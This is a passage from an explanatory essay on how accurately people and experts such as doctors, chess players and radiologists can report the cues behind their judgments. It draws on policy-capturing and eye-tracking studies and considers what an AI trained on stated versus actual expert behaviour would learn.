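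Some of them may have worked out the answers only after hearing about the trick. A person who remembered explaining why they had chosen the duller of two photographs could infer that the computer had swapped them. But people's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention, which suggests that they had registered something at the time. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many people knew what they had chosen and were going along with the experimenter. That would be less alarming for the study of introspection, but it would hardly make explanations more trustworthy, since these people would have given plausible reasons for choices they knew they had not made.

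The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but had a trained interviewer help people describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. This shows that people can recover much more about a decision than they first report, but not that they can identify its causes, because a person can detect a swap just by remembering which face they picked.

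Corneille and Gawronski argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024) that asking people is usually better than using implicit measures, such as timed sorting tasks, which psychologists developed to reveal attitudes that people can't or won't state. Their argument is mainly about measuring what people think and feel, so it gives only limited support to people's accounts of which cues changed their judgments.

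### A hundred choices instead of one

Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people about a single judgment, while Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, looked for patterns over many choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine cues. In two of the studies, nearly 500 people chose between imaginary homes to rent, which varied in cues such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, 235 people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

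Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had cared about each cue. They also said whether they had simplified the task by basing their choices on a single cue, by giving equal weight to every cue they considered, or by looking only at which option was better on each cue, not by how much. Someone who does the last of these gives a home as much credit for being one square metre larger as for being twice the size. The researchers then fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate the weights and method that person had actually used.

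| Study | Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | The same, without people who used only one cue | People who reported their method fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

These are high correlations, especially for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single cue and could get a perfect score by naming it, but leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for the homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

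People knew much less about their method of combining the cues. They did better than chance (about 17%), but in every study more than half got at least part of it wrong. The decision scientists' average prediction, 36%, was almost exactly right. A developer who asked these people for their weights would often get a good answer but might still build an AI that combined the cues wrongly.

Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers measured people's attention, reasoning ability and experience with such choices, and gave them questionnaires about how well they understood themselves. None of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. So a developer can't tell which users give trustworthy reports by asking them how well they understand themselves.

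Morris and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the observer test. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a summary of the facts, but here each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights and method behind them. On average, the observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The observers were also less likely to identify the method correctly.

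These participants were aware of how they had chosen by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, which requires people to explain themselves more accurately than observers can. But participants may still have inferred their reasons from thoughts like "I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home", without observing their thinking at all. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results fully, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the participant in age, background and other ways did no better. They accept, however, that they have not ruled it out.

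### Why the newer results look so different

Much of the difference comes from the cues each study tested. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would suspect, whereas Morris and colleagues listed all nine cues in a table and later asked about each one by name. Morris and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options, so the analysis would have treated any tendency to prefer the home on the right as random noise. The study therefore doesn't contradict the stocking experiment, because people may know quite accurately how much they care about kitchens without knowing that position affects them.

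Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will be accurate about cues as obvious and plausible as the size of a home, so the high correlations alone don't count against it. The better evidence against it is that people outperformed observers who had seen every choice.

The researchers also used better models. According to Morris and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind of choice assumed that everyone weighs all the cues and adds them up, but only 40% of participants in the new studies did so. If a renter looks only at size, a model built on that assumption may estimate the renter's weights badly, and the researcher may then blame the renter when the estimates don't match the renter's own report.

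The participants also had advantages that the shoppers lacked. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and they had a hundred chances to notice a pattern. These conditions probably made people more accurate, although Morris and colleagues point out that so much repetition could have made choosing an unthinking habit. They warn that people may be less aware of a cue's influence outside the laboratory, where nobody sets the cues out in a table.

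### From personal choices to expert judgments

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and they were usually saying what they liked. Unlike a renter's preference for size over other features, a radiologist's judgment that a shadow is cancer can be wrong. The radiologist also has to find the relevant cues in the image, without a list of nine to choose from.

Nisbett and Wilson expected trained experts such as clinicians and stockbrokers to describe how they weigh cues with some accuracy, because these experts study explicit rules about what should count. But Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were remembering the rules rather than observing their own thinking. They suggested testing this by asking a stockbroker how a colleague weighs cues. If the answer predicts the stockbroker's own decisions as well as the stockbroker's self-description does,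 the self-description shows no special insight.

The same training could also mislead, because it gives the doctor who cites family history a plausible reason for every prescription, including those that family history did not affect.

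## Statistical models of expert judgment compared with what experts say

A doctor who cites family history for every prescription may be right about some of them. In policy capturing, a researcher checks such claims against the doctor's judgments of many patients, usually invented ones. (The "policy" is the doctor's usual way of getting from cues to a judgment.)

### Capturing a policy, step by step

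Evans and colleagues used this method with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. They used a computer to generate 130 fictional patients with raised cholesterol, each with a value on 13 cues, from blood pressure and diabetes to occupation and personality. The values were almost independent, with no two cues having a correlation as high as 0.20. Real patients who are overweight often have high blood pressure too, so if a doctor tends to treat such patients, researchers can't tell from their records which of the two cues the doctor responded to.

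The doctors then judged the patients one at a time, clicking on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. They took about 17 seconds over each patient, according to *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a doctoral thesis that covers the same doctors in more detail.

For each doctor separately, the researchers fitted a regression, which is a formula of this form:

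rating = w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × family history + … + w₁₃ × personality + error

The formula measures ratings and cues in standard deviations from their averages, which makes the weights comparable. The regression finds the weights that bring the formula's ratings as close as possible to the doctor's. A weight of 0 means the ratings didn't rise or fall with the cue. The average weight for cholesterol was 0.38, so when a patient's cholesterol was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.38 of a standard deviation higher, or about 9 points on the 100-point line for a typical doctor.

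Finally, an interviewer collected the doctors' stated weights. For each cue, the doctors said which end had made them more likely to prescribe and rated the cue's influence from 0 to 10.

### What the doctors said and what they did

The table shows results for seven of the cues. A weight is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. In each pair of numbers, the first is the number of doctors for whom the cue favoured prescribing, and the second is the number for whom it weighed against prescribing.

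| Cue | Average fitted weight | Significant weight (of 33 doctors) | Said it counted (of 34 doctors) | Median stated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 0.38 | 31, 0 | 34, 0 | 9 |
| Patient wants treatment | 0.17 | 16, 0 | 27, 0 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 0.15 | 20, 2 | 28, 3 | 7 |
| Hardened arteries | 0.09 | 6, 0 | 28, 0 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 0.06 | 7, 0 | 31, 0 | 7 |
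| Occupation | 0.03 | 3, 0 | 3, 7 | 0 |
| Smoking | −0.09 | 3, 11 | 11, 19 | −3.5 |

The doctors were right that cholesterol mattered most. But they rated family history as highly as diabetes, although family history had a significant weight for only 7 of them, compared with 22 for diabetes.

Doctors often said they had used a cue that had no significant weight in the regression, and this accounted for most of the mismatches. The cues they said they had ignored usually had no significant weight. In Harries's figures for individual doctors, family history had no significant weight for 23 of the 30 who said it counted, or for any of the three who rated it 0.

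Doctors were usually right about the cues they ignored, but this is less impressive than it sounds. On average, they had significant weights for only four of the 13 cues, so someone who picked a cue at random and called it unused would be right about 70% of the time. Still, a developer could treat the cues a doctor reports using as candidates, since they will probably include most of the cues that matter, along with several that don't.

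Smoking is a partial exception, because some doctors got its direction wrong. Of the 14 doctors with a significant weight for smoking, 11 described its direction correctly. Two said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe when it made them less likely, and one made the opposite mistake.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew the risk factors but could not weigh so many at once. If so, a doctor who says "I took family history into account" may be describing something they tried but failed to do.

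### Is the regression to blame?

A weight that isn't significant may still be real, because 130 cases can reveal only fairly large effects. For nearly independent cues, the uncertainty of each weight, called its standard error, is roughly

√[(1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)]

where n is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and R² is the share of the variation in a doctor's ratings that the regression explains. Harries gives an average R² of 0.42, so the standard error is √(0.58/116), or about 0.07. A fitted weight has to be about twice that, 0.14, to count as significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cue, the study would need the cue's true weight to be about 0.20, which is more than half the average weight of cholesterol.

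A weight of 0.14 isn't trivial. If equal numbers of patients had no family history, an affected distant relative and an affected close relative, a typical doctor with this weight would rate those with an affected close relative about 8 points higher than those with no family history. A doctor could respond to family history this much and still have about an even chance of appearing to ignore it.

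The figure of 7 out of 33 therefore exaggerates how many doctors ignored family history. Their average weight of 0.06 is also more than three standard errors above zero, so as a group they did use it a little.

The doctors did not use family history nearly as much as they said. Harries converted their stated ratings into weights, and on average they gave family history almost two-thirds as much weight as cholesterol. In the fitted weights, it had about one-sixth as much. Harries's figures imply that if each doctor had used family history as much as they claimed, and had otherwise been just as unpredictable, about 20 of the 33 would have had a significant weight for it. Only 7 did. The doctors therefore did overstate their use of family history, though "ignored" is too strong a word for what many of them did with it.

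Another possible problem is that the regression only adds up cues. If a doctor considered family history only in patients who don't smoke, for example, a simple sum would understate its importance. Morris and colleagues made a similar complaint about older studies of personal choice. In a later study of 36 doctors, Harries tried more flexible formulas, including some based on rules the doctors had described. These fitted 21 doctors' prescribing better, but those doctors did not differ significantly from the other 15 in self-insight. This counts against the idea that complicated rules explain the mismatch, although some doctors may have used rules that Harries did not try.

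The doctors were also inconsistent. When 30 of them rated the first 30 patients again about ten months after the first study, their old and new ratings had an average correlation of only 0.35. No description could closely match a policy that keeps changing, but inconsistency doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mismatch. The doctors were more consistent when deciding whether to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine, with a correlation of 0.71 between old and new ratings, yet their stated weights matched their fitted weights hardly any better (an average correlation of 0.69, against 0.66 for the cholesterol drug).

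### What the doctors may have been describing

Perhaps the doctors were reporting which facts they had looked at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) tested this idea with 30 doctors. The computer now hid each fact about a patient until the doctor pressed a key to see it. According to the thesis, a typical doctor looked at between six and seven facts per patient, but on average only about four cues had a significant effect on a doctor's ratings.

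Harries took the 19 doctors whose policies had changed little since the first study and compared the weights they stated in that study with their behaviour in the new one. On average, the stated weights correlated 0.65 with how often the doctors looked at each cue and 0.46 with how much each cue affected their ratings. A doctor who always checks the family history may remember checking it and conclude that it mattered.

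Part of this difference may arise because a computer can count key presses exactly, while fitted weights contain random error, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Medical training could also lead doctors both to look at family history and to rate it highly. The doctors' stated policies were more alike than their fitted ones, as we would expect if the doctors were partly repeating what they had learned. Harries found support for both explanations and could not separate them.

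### Evidence that people know more than they can say

Reilly and Doherty, whose experiments Harries describes, thought people might recognise their own policies even if they could not describe them in numbers. They had students judge job offers or possible room-mates, then showed them the fitted policies of everyone in the group. The students picked out their own far more often than they would have by chance.

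Harries repeated this test with the Plymouth doctors about ten months after they had judged the patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights fitted by regression and chose the three most likely to be their own, so a guess had a 25% chance of including the right one. For the cholesterol drug, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart, and for the migraine drugs 12 of 30 did. They did about equally well with charts of the weights they had stated themselves (18 and 12 of 30).

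This shows that the doctors knew something about their policies, but perhaps not very much. A doctor who remembers being unusually hard on smokers could find the right chart from a single bar. The doctors who recognised their fitted policies had not described them significantly better than those who didn't. Recognition could still be useful to a developer. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing users a model of their choices, and a user who can't write down a policy may still be able to reject one that is clearly wrong.

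Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about self-reports in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*. They tracked the eyes of 18 professionals in the science industry and 26 students while they rated 30 possible research collaborations, which varied on 16 cues. The participants then ranked the cues by importance. In both groups, these rankings were consistent with how the cues had affected their ratings.

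But 30 cases are very few for estimating 16 weights. If these participants were as predictable as the Plymouth doctors, the standard error of each person's weights would be about 0.21, three times as large as in Plymouth. A weight would then have to reach about 0.45 to count as significant. So the study is better evidence about the groups than about any one person in them, and many members of a group can misjudge their own cues even when the group is right overall about which cues matter most to it.

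The average correlation between stated and fitted weights also varies widely between studies, from 0.20 to 0.92 in the research that Harries reviews. The highest figure comes from Reilly and Doherty's work with students, in a version where the cues were correlated as they are in real life. By contrast, Kirwan and colleagues found that for 49 of 89 doctors assessing rheumatoid arthritis, equal weights predicted their judgments better than their own stated weights did. A developer who wants to know whether a particular doctor's account is accurate would have to test that doctor.

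### When a model of the judge beats the judge

So far, the weights describe a doctor's judgments without showing whether they are any good. To test that, a researcher also needs the outcomes, such as which patients later had heart attacks. The researcher can then fit two regressions to the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the doctor's judgments. The lens model equation connects them:

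rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the doctor's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the doctor's judgments and the outcomes. G is the agreement between the two regressions, which is high if the doctor weights the cues in the way that best predicts the outcomes. Rₑ is how predictable the outcomes are from the cues. Rₛ, often called consistency, is how predictable the doctor's judgments are from the cues. C measures unmodelled skill, which is any tendency for the doctor to be right in ways the regressions miss.

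Suppose agreement is 0.9, predictability is 0.8, consistency is 0.7 and there is no unmodelled skill. The doctor's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. If we replace the doctor with the regression fitted to the doctor's own judgments, consistency rises to 1, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. Accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The regression adds no knowledge about patients to the doctor's, but it is more accurate because it applies the doctor's weights without the doctor's random errors.

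Psychologists call this bootstrapping, and it does not always work. A low Rₛ may mean the doctor is erratic, but it may also mean the doctor is following a good rule that a simple sum can't express, or has noticed something that isn't on the list of cues. In that case C is above zero and the model's advantage over the doctor shrinks. With the numbers above, C would have to exceed about 0.50 for the doctor to beat the model, which is a lot of skill for a regression to miss. The Plymouth doctors' ratings changed so much between sittings that some of what the regression missed was almost certainly error.

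The equation also shows that low accuracy isn't always the judge's fault. Harries describes a study by Tape and colleagues in which the information available to doctors predicted pneumonia less well in some American states, particularly Illinois, than in others. The accuracy of the doctors' estimates of who had pneumonia differed between states in a similar way.

### Cues that nobody thought to list

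Policy capturing can only weigh the cues that researchers include. If the Plymouth doctors would have been swayed by a patient's accent, 130 lines of text could not have shown it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found a way to search for such cues in judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict the decisions from nothing but the pixels of each defendant's mug shot. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in who went to jail. (This doesn't mean half of all the variation, because much of what judges decide can't be predicted from the available data.)

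A list of pixels is no use as an explanation, so Ludwig and Mullainathan put what the algorithm had learned into words. They generated artificial faces that differed in the algorithm's predicted chance that a judge would jail the person. People then compared the faces and described what had changed. Their descriptions pointed to two features, how well-groomed the defendant looked and how heavy the face was. The researchers report that neither demographics, such as race, nor earlier psychological research explained these features, and that even experts did not know about them.

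If judges respond to grooming, they are using a cue they would be unlikely to name and many would disown. But court records are weaker evidence of this than an experiment would be, because nobody varied the defendants' faces while keeping everything else the same. A well-groomed defendant may also speak differently in court or have a family member waiting outside, and the judge may be responding to those differences. In Plymouth, the computer set each cue almost independently of the others, so the doctors' fitted weights come much closer to showing cause and effect.

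### What an AI would learn from each

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example has to choose what to train its AI on. An AI fitted to the doctors' stated weights would weigh family history, hardened arteries and high blood pressure heavily. It would follow what the doctors were taught more closely than what they do, which might make its judgments better than theirs. If Evans and colleagues are right that the doctors wanted to weigh all these risks but could not manage it, the AI would do what the doctors intended. But it would also reproduce the doctors' mistaken beliefs. When Harries asked doctors to judge patients' risk of heart disease, many rated younger people as at greater risk, although the risk rises with age.

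An AI fitted to the doctors' decisions would rely mostly on cholesterol, diabetes and what the patient wanted. If the clinic trained a separate AI on each doctor, each one would reproduce that doctor's habits with less random error. But if the clinic pooled the decisions, the AI would average conflicting policies. The average weight for smoking was −0.09, which would make the AI slightly less likely to recommend treatment for any smoker. Eleven of the Plymouth doctors were clearly reluctant to treat smokers and three clearly favoured it, so the average would misrepresent both groups. And if the AI could see patients' faces, it might learn to imitate reactions to them that the doctors did not know they had.

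An AI fitted to patient outcomes would not have to copy the doctors. In the lens model example, the doctor's accuracy was 0.50 and the model of the doctor reached 0.72, but a regression fitted to the outcomes would reach 0.80 because it would also correct the doctor's weights. A more flexible AI with more cues might do better still, and might use some cues that no doctor would mention. It could also learn shortcuts, as in the story of the postcode and the heart clinic.

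Outcome data are also incomplete. As Harries points out, a doctor never finds out whether a treatment they decided against would have helped. A court can't observe whether a defendant it jailed would have committed a crime if released. An AI trained on such records learns only what happened after the decisions people made, so it may go wrong on the kinds of cases they always decided the same way.

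Outcomes also leave out things doctors care about. Sixteen of the 33 doctors were significantly more likely to prescribe to patients who wanted the drug, but an AI trained only to prevent heart attacks would not learn to consider patients' wishes unless they happened to predict heart attacks. Smoking raises the same problem. In Harries's later study, doctors prescribed only to patients they judged to be at high risk, but some withheld the drug from high-risk patients who smoked. In the earlier interviews, some doctors had said they hoped withholding treatment would make patients quit, and others asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. Outcome data could be used to test whether withholding the drug makes people quit, but not to decide who deserves help.

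## Eye-tracking studies of experts

The Plymouth doctors judged patients described by 13 cues, so the researchers knew what to put in the regression. An X-ray or a chess position has no such list, so researchers often record where experts look in order to find out which parts they use.

An eye-tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films the reflection on its surface. It uses the reflection's position relative to the centre of the pupil to calculate where the person is looking. The eye alternates between fixations, pauses of about a tenth of a second or longer, and quick jumps called saccades (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The recording shows which places a person looked at, in what order, how often and for how long.

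Eye tracking records where a person looks, but it doesn't show which cues they used. To infer that from their gaze, a researcher has to assume that the person paid attention to what they were looking at, recognised it, and let it affect their judgment. Each assumption is reasonable but can fail. For example, people can attend to something without moving their eyes towards it, as when they watch a stranger from the corner of their eye.

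People tend to use what they look at. In *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding* (2026), people viewed photographs and then described them. Their fixations lasted an average of 293 milliseconds on things they later mentioned and 269 milliseconds on things nobody mentioned. The study covered almost 87,000 fixations, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is far too small for a researcher to tell from one fixation whether the person will use what they are looking at.

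### Do people know where they looked?

A radiologist might say, "I always check the top of each lung first." An eye-tracker can test a statement like this, and most people's reports of where they looked match the recordings poorly.

In *Even if I showed you where you looked* (Kok, Aizenman and colleagues, 2017), 17 people searched crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds at a time. After some of the pictures, they clicked on 12 places where they thought they had just looked. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and the real fixations, and found that the two sets overlapped by 26%. Chance would have produced 21%, and the ceiling was 66%, so people got only a ninth of the way from chance to the ceiling. On half of the trials, a bright spot had followed their gaze during the search, but this raised the overlap only to 28%.

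Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe reported a similar failure in 2016. According to *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* (Mahon, Clarke and Hunt, 2018), people in that study remembered where they had just looked no better than if they had guessed where other people would look. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often explained their own judgments no better than outside observers did.

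In one experiment from *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (2017), by Clarke, Mahon and colleagues, people saw a photograph for three seconds and named about five objects in it. On some trials, the researchers then asked them whether they had looked directly at a particular object. People said yes about 14% of the time for objects they had neither looked at nor named, 33% for objects they had looked at but not named, and 63% for objects they had named but not looked at. So they seem to have relied mainly on remembering that the object was there.

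In another experiment, people searched "Where's Wally" pictures (the British name for the same books). Later they saw each picture again with two lines drawn on it, one tracing their own gaze and the other another person's. If both people had been searching for the same thing, participants could not tell which line was theirs. If the other person had been searching for something else, they chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time. Clarke and colleagues suspect that participants worked out what each searcher had been looking for and picked the line that fitted their own task.

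Both of those tasks were hard, so the researchers made the third experiment as easy as they could. People moved their eyes to a single target and immediately watched a replay of either their own eye movement or somebody else's. They knew they would be asked whose it was, but were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They tended to say that accurate movements were their own and that movements that overshot the target and came back were somebody else's.

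Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had students look at 48 photographs for two and a half seconds each. About ten minutes later, the students saw each photograph with two sets of dots and were asked to choose the set that marked their own fixations. They did fairly well when the other dots were in random places. When the other dots marked another student's fixations on the same photograph, they were right about 55% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. Many thought they were guessing.

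These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Foulsham and Kingstone accept that their students may have remembered a refrigerator and inferred that they must have looked at it, which is how Clarke and colleagues think people usually answer. The two groups still disagree about whether people have any memory of looking apart from such inferences, but if they do, it is weak. The inference is often right, because people tend to look at the things they remember. But a radiologist who relied on it would leave out the places where they looked and noticed nothing, and one of those could contain a missed tumour.

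None of these studies tested experts on images from their own field. The participants in Clarke's and Foulsham's experiments were students and other members of a university, and searching for Wally is not much like reading a scan. Mahon and colleagues did include two of themselves as participants, and both knew a great deal about eye movements. The task was to look straight at an orange circle while an irrelevant red one sometimes appeared. When the red one appeared, participants looked at it about half the time. They failed to report most of these errors, and the two researchers were about as unaware of theirs as the other participants were.

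Brunyé and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about radiologists. They describe a procedure that shows clinicians which regions of an image they looked at longest and lets them reconsider, which improved their decisions. This would make sense if the clinicians hadn't known where they had looked longest, but a second look might have helped them anyway.

### The checkmate that chess experts missed

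A person who can't list their fixations may still know roughly what they were searching for. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, review two studies they published in 2008 that put this to the test with chess experts. (*Einstellung* is the German word psychologists use when a familiar idea stops people from finding a better one.)

The players saw a position and had to find the quickest way to force checkmate. The position had two solutions. One was a "smothered mate", in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Every good player knows this pattern, and here it took five moves. The other solution was less familiar but took only three.

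The players, who were thinking aloud, all quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for a shorter solution. Many never found one and said the smothered mate was the quickest. The researchers then showed these players the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the shorter solution, which took three moves.

The table gives the percentage of players at each level who found the shorter solution. Chess ratings average about 1500, with a standard deviation of about 200. The weaker players saw only the altered position.

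| Level | Standard deviations above average | Smothered mate available | Smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations below them did without it. A player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. (The comparison is rough for Candidate Masters, since nobody can score below 0%.)

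Having already spent time on the original position slowed the experts down on the altered one, so it does not explain why they solved it. They took 78 seconds on average, while experts of similar strength who had never seen the original took 37.

In the second study, the researchers tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody who saw the original position found the shorter solution, and everybody who saw the altered one did. The players with the original position said that after spotting the smothered mate they had looked for something quicker. Yet their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares needed for the shorter solution.

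These players were honest, and they probably were trying to find another solution, but they wrongly believed they were considering the position with an open mind. Their first idea was still directing their attention. A chess program built on their description would put the smothered mate aside and examine the rest of the board, and it might well find the three-move solution, whereas a program that copied their eye movements would probably miss it as they did.

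Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect has limits. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices, all active club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. Each of the four test positions contained a move that seemed to lead to a familiar checkmate but did not, and a better move elsewhere on the board.

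In one position the familiar move was good, though not the best. Eight of the 17 experts chose it, and so did eight of the 17 novices. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts and few of the novices chose it, and both groups gradually looked away from that part of the board. So people seem to miss a better idea mainly when the familiar one works well enough that nothing prompts them to give it up. The same may be true of experts outside chess, since their usual methods mostly work well enough.

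The other nine experts found the best move in the first position. They said afterwards that they had ruled out the checkmate and then considered other parts of the board. The recordings support this account, because their eyes gradually moved away from the region of the familiar move. So experts can sometimes describe their search correctly, but we would need the recordings to know which ones do.

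Sheridan and Reingold also warn against relying on total looking time. The experts who found the best move kept returning to the region of the familiar move in short, frequent glances. Their comments suggest that some were planning how the best move would help the pieces there. A player who can't let go of an idea and one planning around a better idea may therefore spend similar amounts of time looking at the same squares. This complicates the earlier study a little, since a player searching for a quicker checkmate has good reason to keep looking at the king. But that reason doesn't explain why all the players in that study missed a solution they could find once the familiar one was no longer available.

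### What radiologists look at and miss

Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss a second. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that, as in chess, the first finding may draw attention towards similar features. But Brunyé and colleagues describe work by Berbaum and others in which finding one nodule (a small lump) in a lung changed how willing radiologists were to report further nodules, but did not reduce their ability to detect them. So a radiologist may have seen something that the report leaves out.

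Kundel and Nodine tried to separate these possibilities in the 1970s, in a study that Brunyé and colleagues summarise. They recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the errors into three kinds:

- In about 30% of errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule, which the researchers called a failure of search.
- In about 25%, the radiologist looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds. The researchers took this to mean that the radiologist had not recognised it as something distinct from its background.
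- In about 45%, the radiologist looked for longer than that. The researchers inferred that the radiologist had noticed the nodule and wrongly dismissed it.

"Near" meant within 2.8 degrees, which is about 3 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away.

If these figures are right, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. They did not use any of those nodules as cues, because each report would have been the same without the nodule. But a list of the radiologists' cues based on their fixations would have included all of them.

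The distinction between the last two kinds of error is less certain. No event in the brain is known to happen at exactly 600 milliseconds, and later researchers used a cutoff of one second, which would move some errors from "dismissed" to "not recognised". Brunyé and colleagues also point out that people look longer at things they find hard to make out, so a long look may mean that the radiologist tried and failed to recognise the nodule. In a study by Manning and colleagues, radiologists looked longer at healthy spots they wrongly reported than at nodules they correctly reported. Brunyé and colleagues recommend combining eye-tracking with other evidence, such as having radiologists name or mark each feature when they recognise it.

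In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and radiologists who were searching for lung nodules failed to notice it. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues cite this study in *GazeXPErT* (2026) as evidence that an expert can look directly at a target without perceiving it. A fixation therefore doesn't prove that somebody noticed what was there. The study doesn't show how often radiologists overlook tumours, since nobody had asked them to look for gorillas and ignoring what is irrelevant is part of searching well.

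### Detecting cancer at a glance

Radiologists can also respond to things they have not looked at. Many say they sometimes sense that a scan is abnormal before they can point to anything wrong with it. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) reviews experiments that support these reports. After seeing a chest X-ray or mammogram for 200 to 500 milliseconds, radiologists can tell normal images from abnormal ones better than chance. They can't have searched the image in that time, because half a second allows only about two fixations.

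Radiologists can still do better than chance with a piece of an abnormal mammogram that does not include the tumour, or with an image of the woman's other breast, so their success does not depend on glimpsing the tumour. In other studies, they gave higher abnormality ratings to mammograms with no visible tumour when the woman developed cancer two or three years later than when she did not. Raat and colleagues think that radiologists are responding to the overall texture of the tissue, much as people can recognise a photograph of a forest before they pick out any particular tree.

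After a half-second glance at a mammogram, radiologists judge it better than chance, but not accurately enough for a clinic to rely on. When the mammogram contains a single mass, they can sometimes say roughly where it is. Still, their judgments also appear to depend on the texture of the tissue, a cue that they can't describe and that an eye-tracker can't pick out because it is spread over the whole image.

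Radiologists may acquire this ability by seeing thousands of images, without being taught it. Raat and colleagues trained 15 people with no medical background, telling them after each mammogram only whether it was normal or abnormal. Twelve improved on every type of abnormal image, including those with no visible tumour, so they had learned to use a cue that nobody had described to them. A week later, they had lost much of their improvement on the images with no visible tumour.

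Raat and colleagues also gave the images to an AI that performs well at detecting breast cancer. It recognised mammograms with visible tumours but struggled with those that contained only the overall signs of abnormality. The experts seem to use a cue that the AI lacked, which is the reverse of the usual worry that an AI will use cues experts don't. The AI's developers could not have learned about this cue by asking radiologists what they look for.

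Some influences on an expert's diagnosis are not in the image. Brunyé and colleagues describe a study by Evans and colleagues that showed clinicians the same cases in two settings. Half of all the cases were abnormal in the laboratory, but fewer than 1% were in everyday clinical work, where the clinicians missed many more of the abnormal cases. Everyday work may differ from an experiment in other ways, such as time pressure, but members of the public also miss more targets in laboratory searches when targets are rare. The share of targets they found fell from about 93% to 70% when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. The rarity of a disease can therefore affect whether an expert reports it, and no recording of their gaze would show this.

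### Why a record of gaze is not a list of cues

Wu and colleagues have published one of the most detailed records of how experts read scans. Seven specialists and six trainees read 346 whole-body scans of cancer patients while a device recorded their gaze 60 times a second, for almost 66 hours in total. The scans combined PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar that tumours consume quickly, with CT, which shows the anatomy.

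The readers spent less than 8% of the time looking at tumours. According to Wu and colleagues, they spent far more time searching the rest of the body for clues to help them interpret what they had found. A bright spot on a PET scan may be a tumour, an inflamed lymph node or a patch of fat that burns sugar to produce heat. To decide which, the reader has to compare the spot with the anatomy around it and with the pattern of disease elsewhere.

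If a developer ranked the cues in these scans by how long the readers looked at them, the tumours would account for less than a twelfth of the viewing time, even though they mattered most to the readers' conclusions. The rest would be healthy organs that the readers checked and ruled out, anatomy that helped them identify a bright spot, and places their eyes crossed on the way to somewhere else. The recording alone doesn't separate these. The developer couldn't discard the healthy organs either, because finding no cancer in the liver can change what a doctor concludes about the patient as much as finding some.

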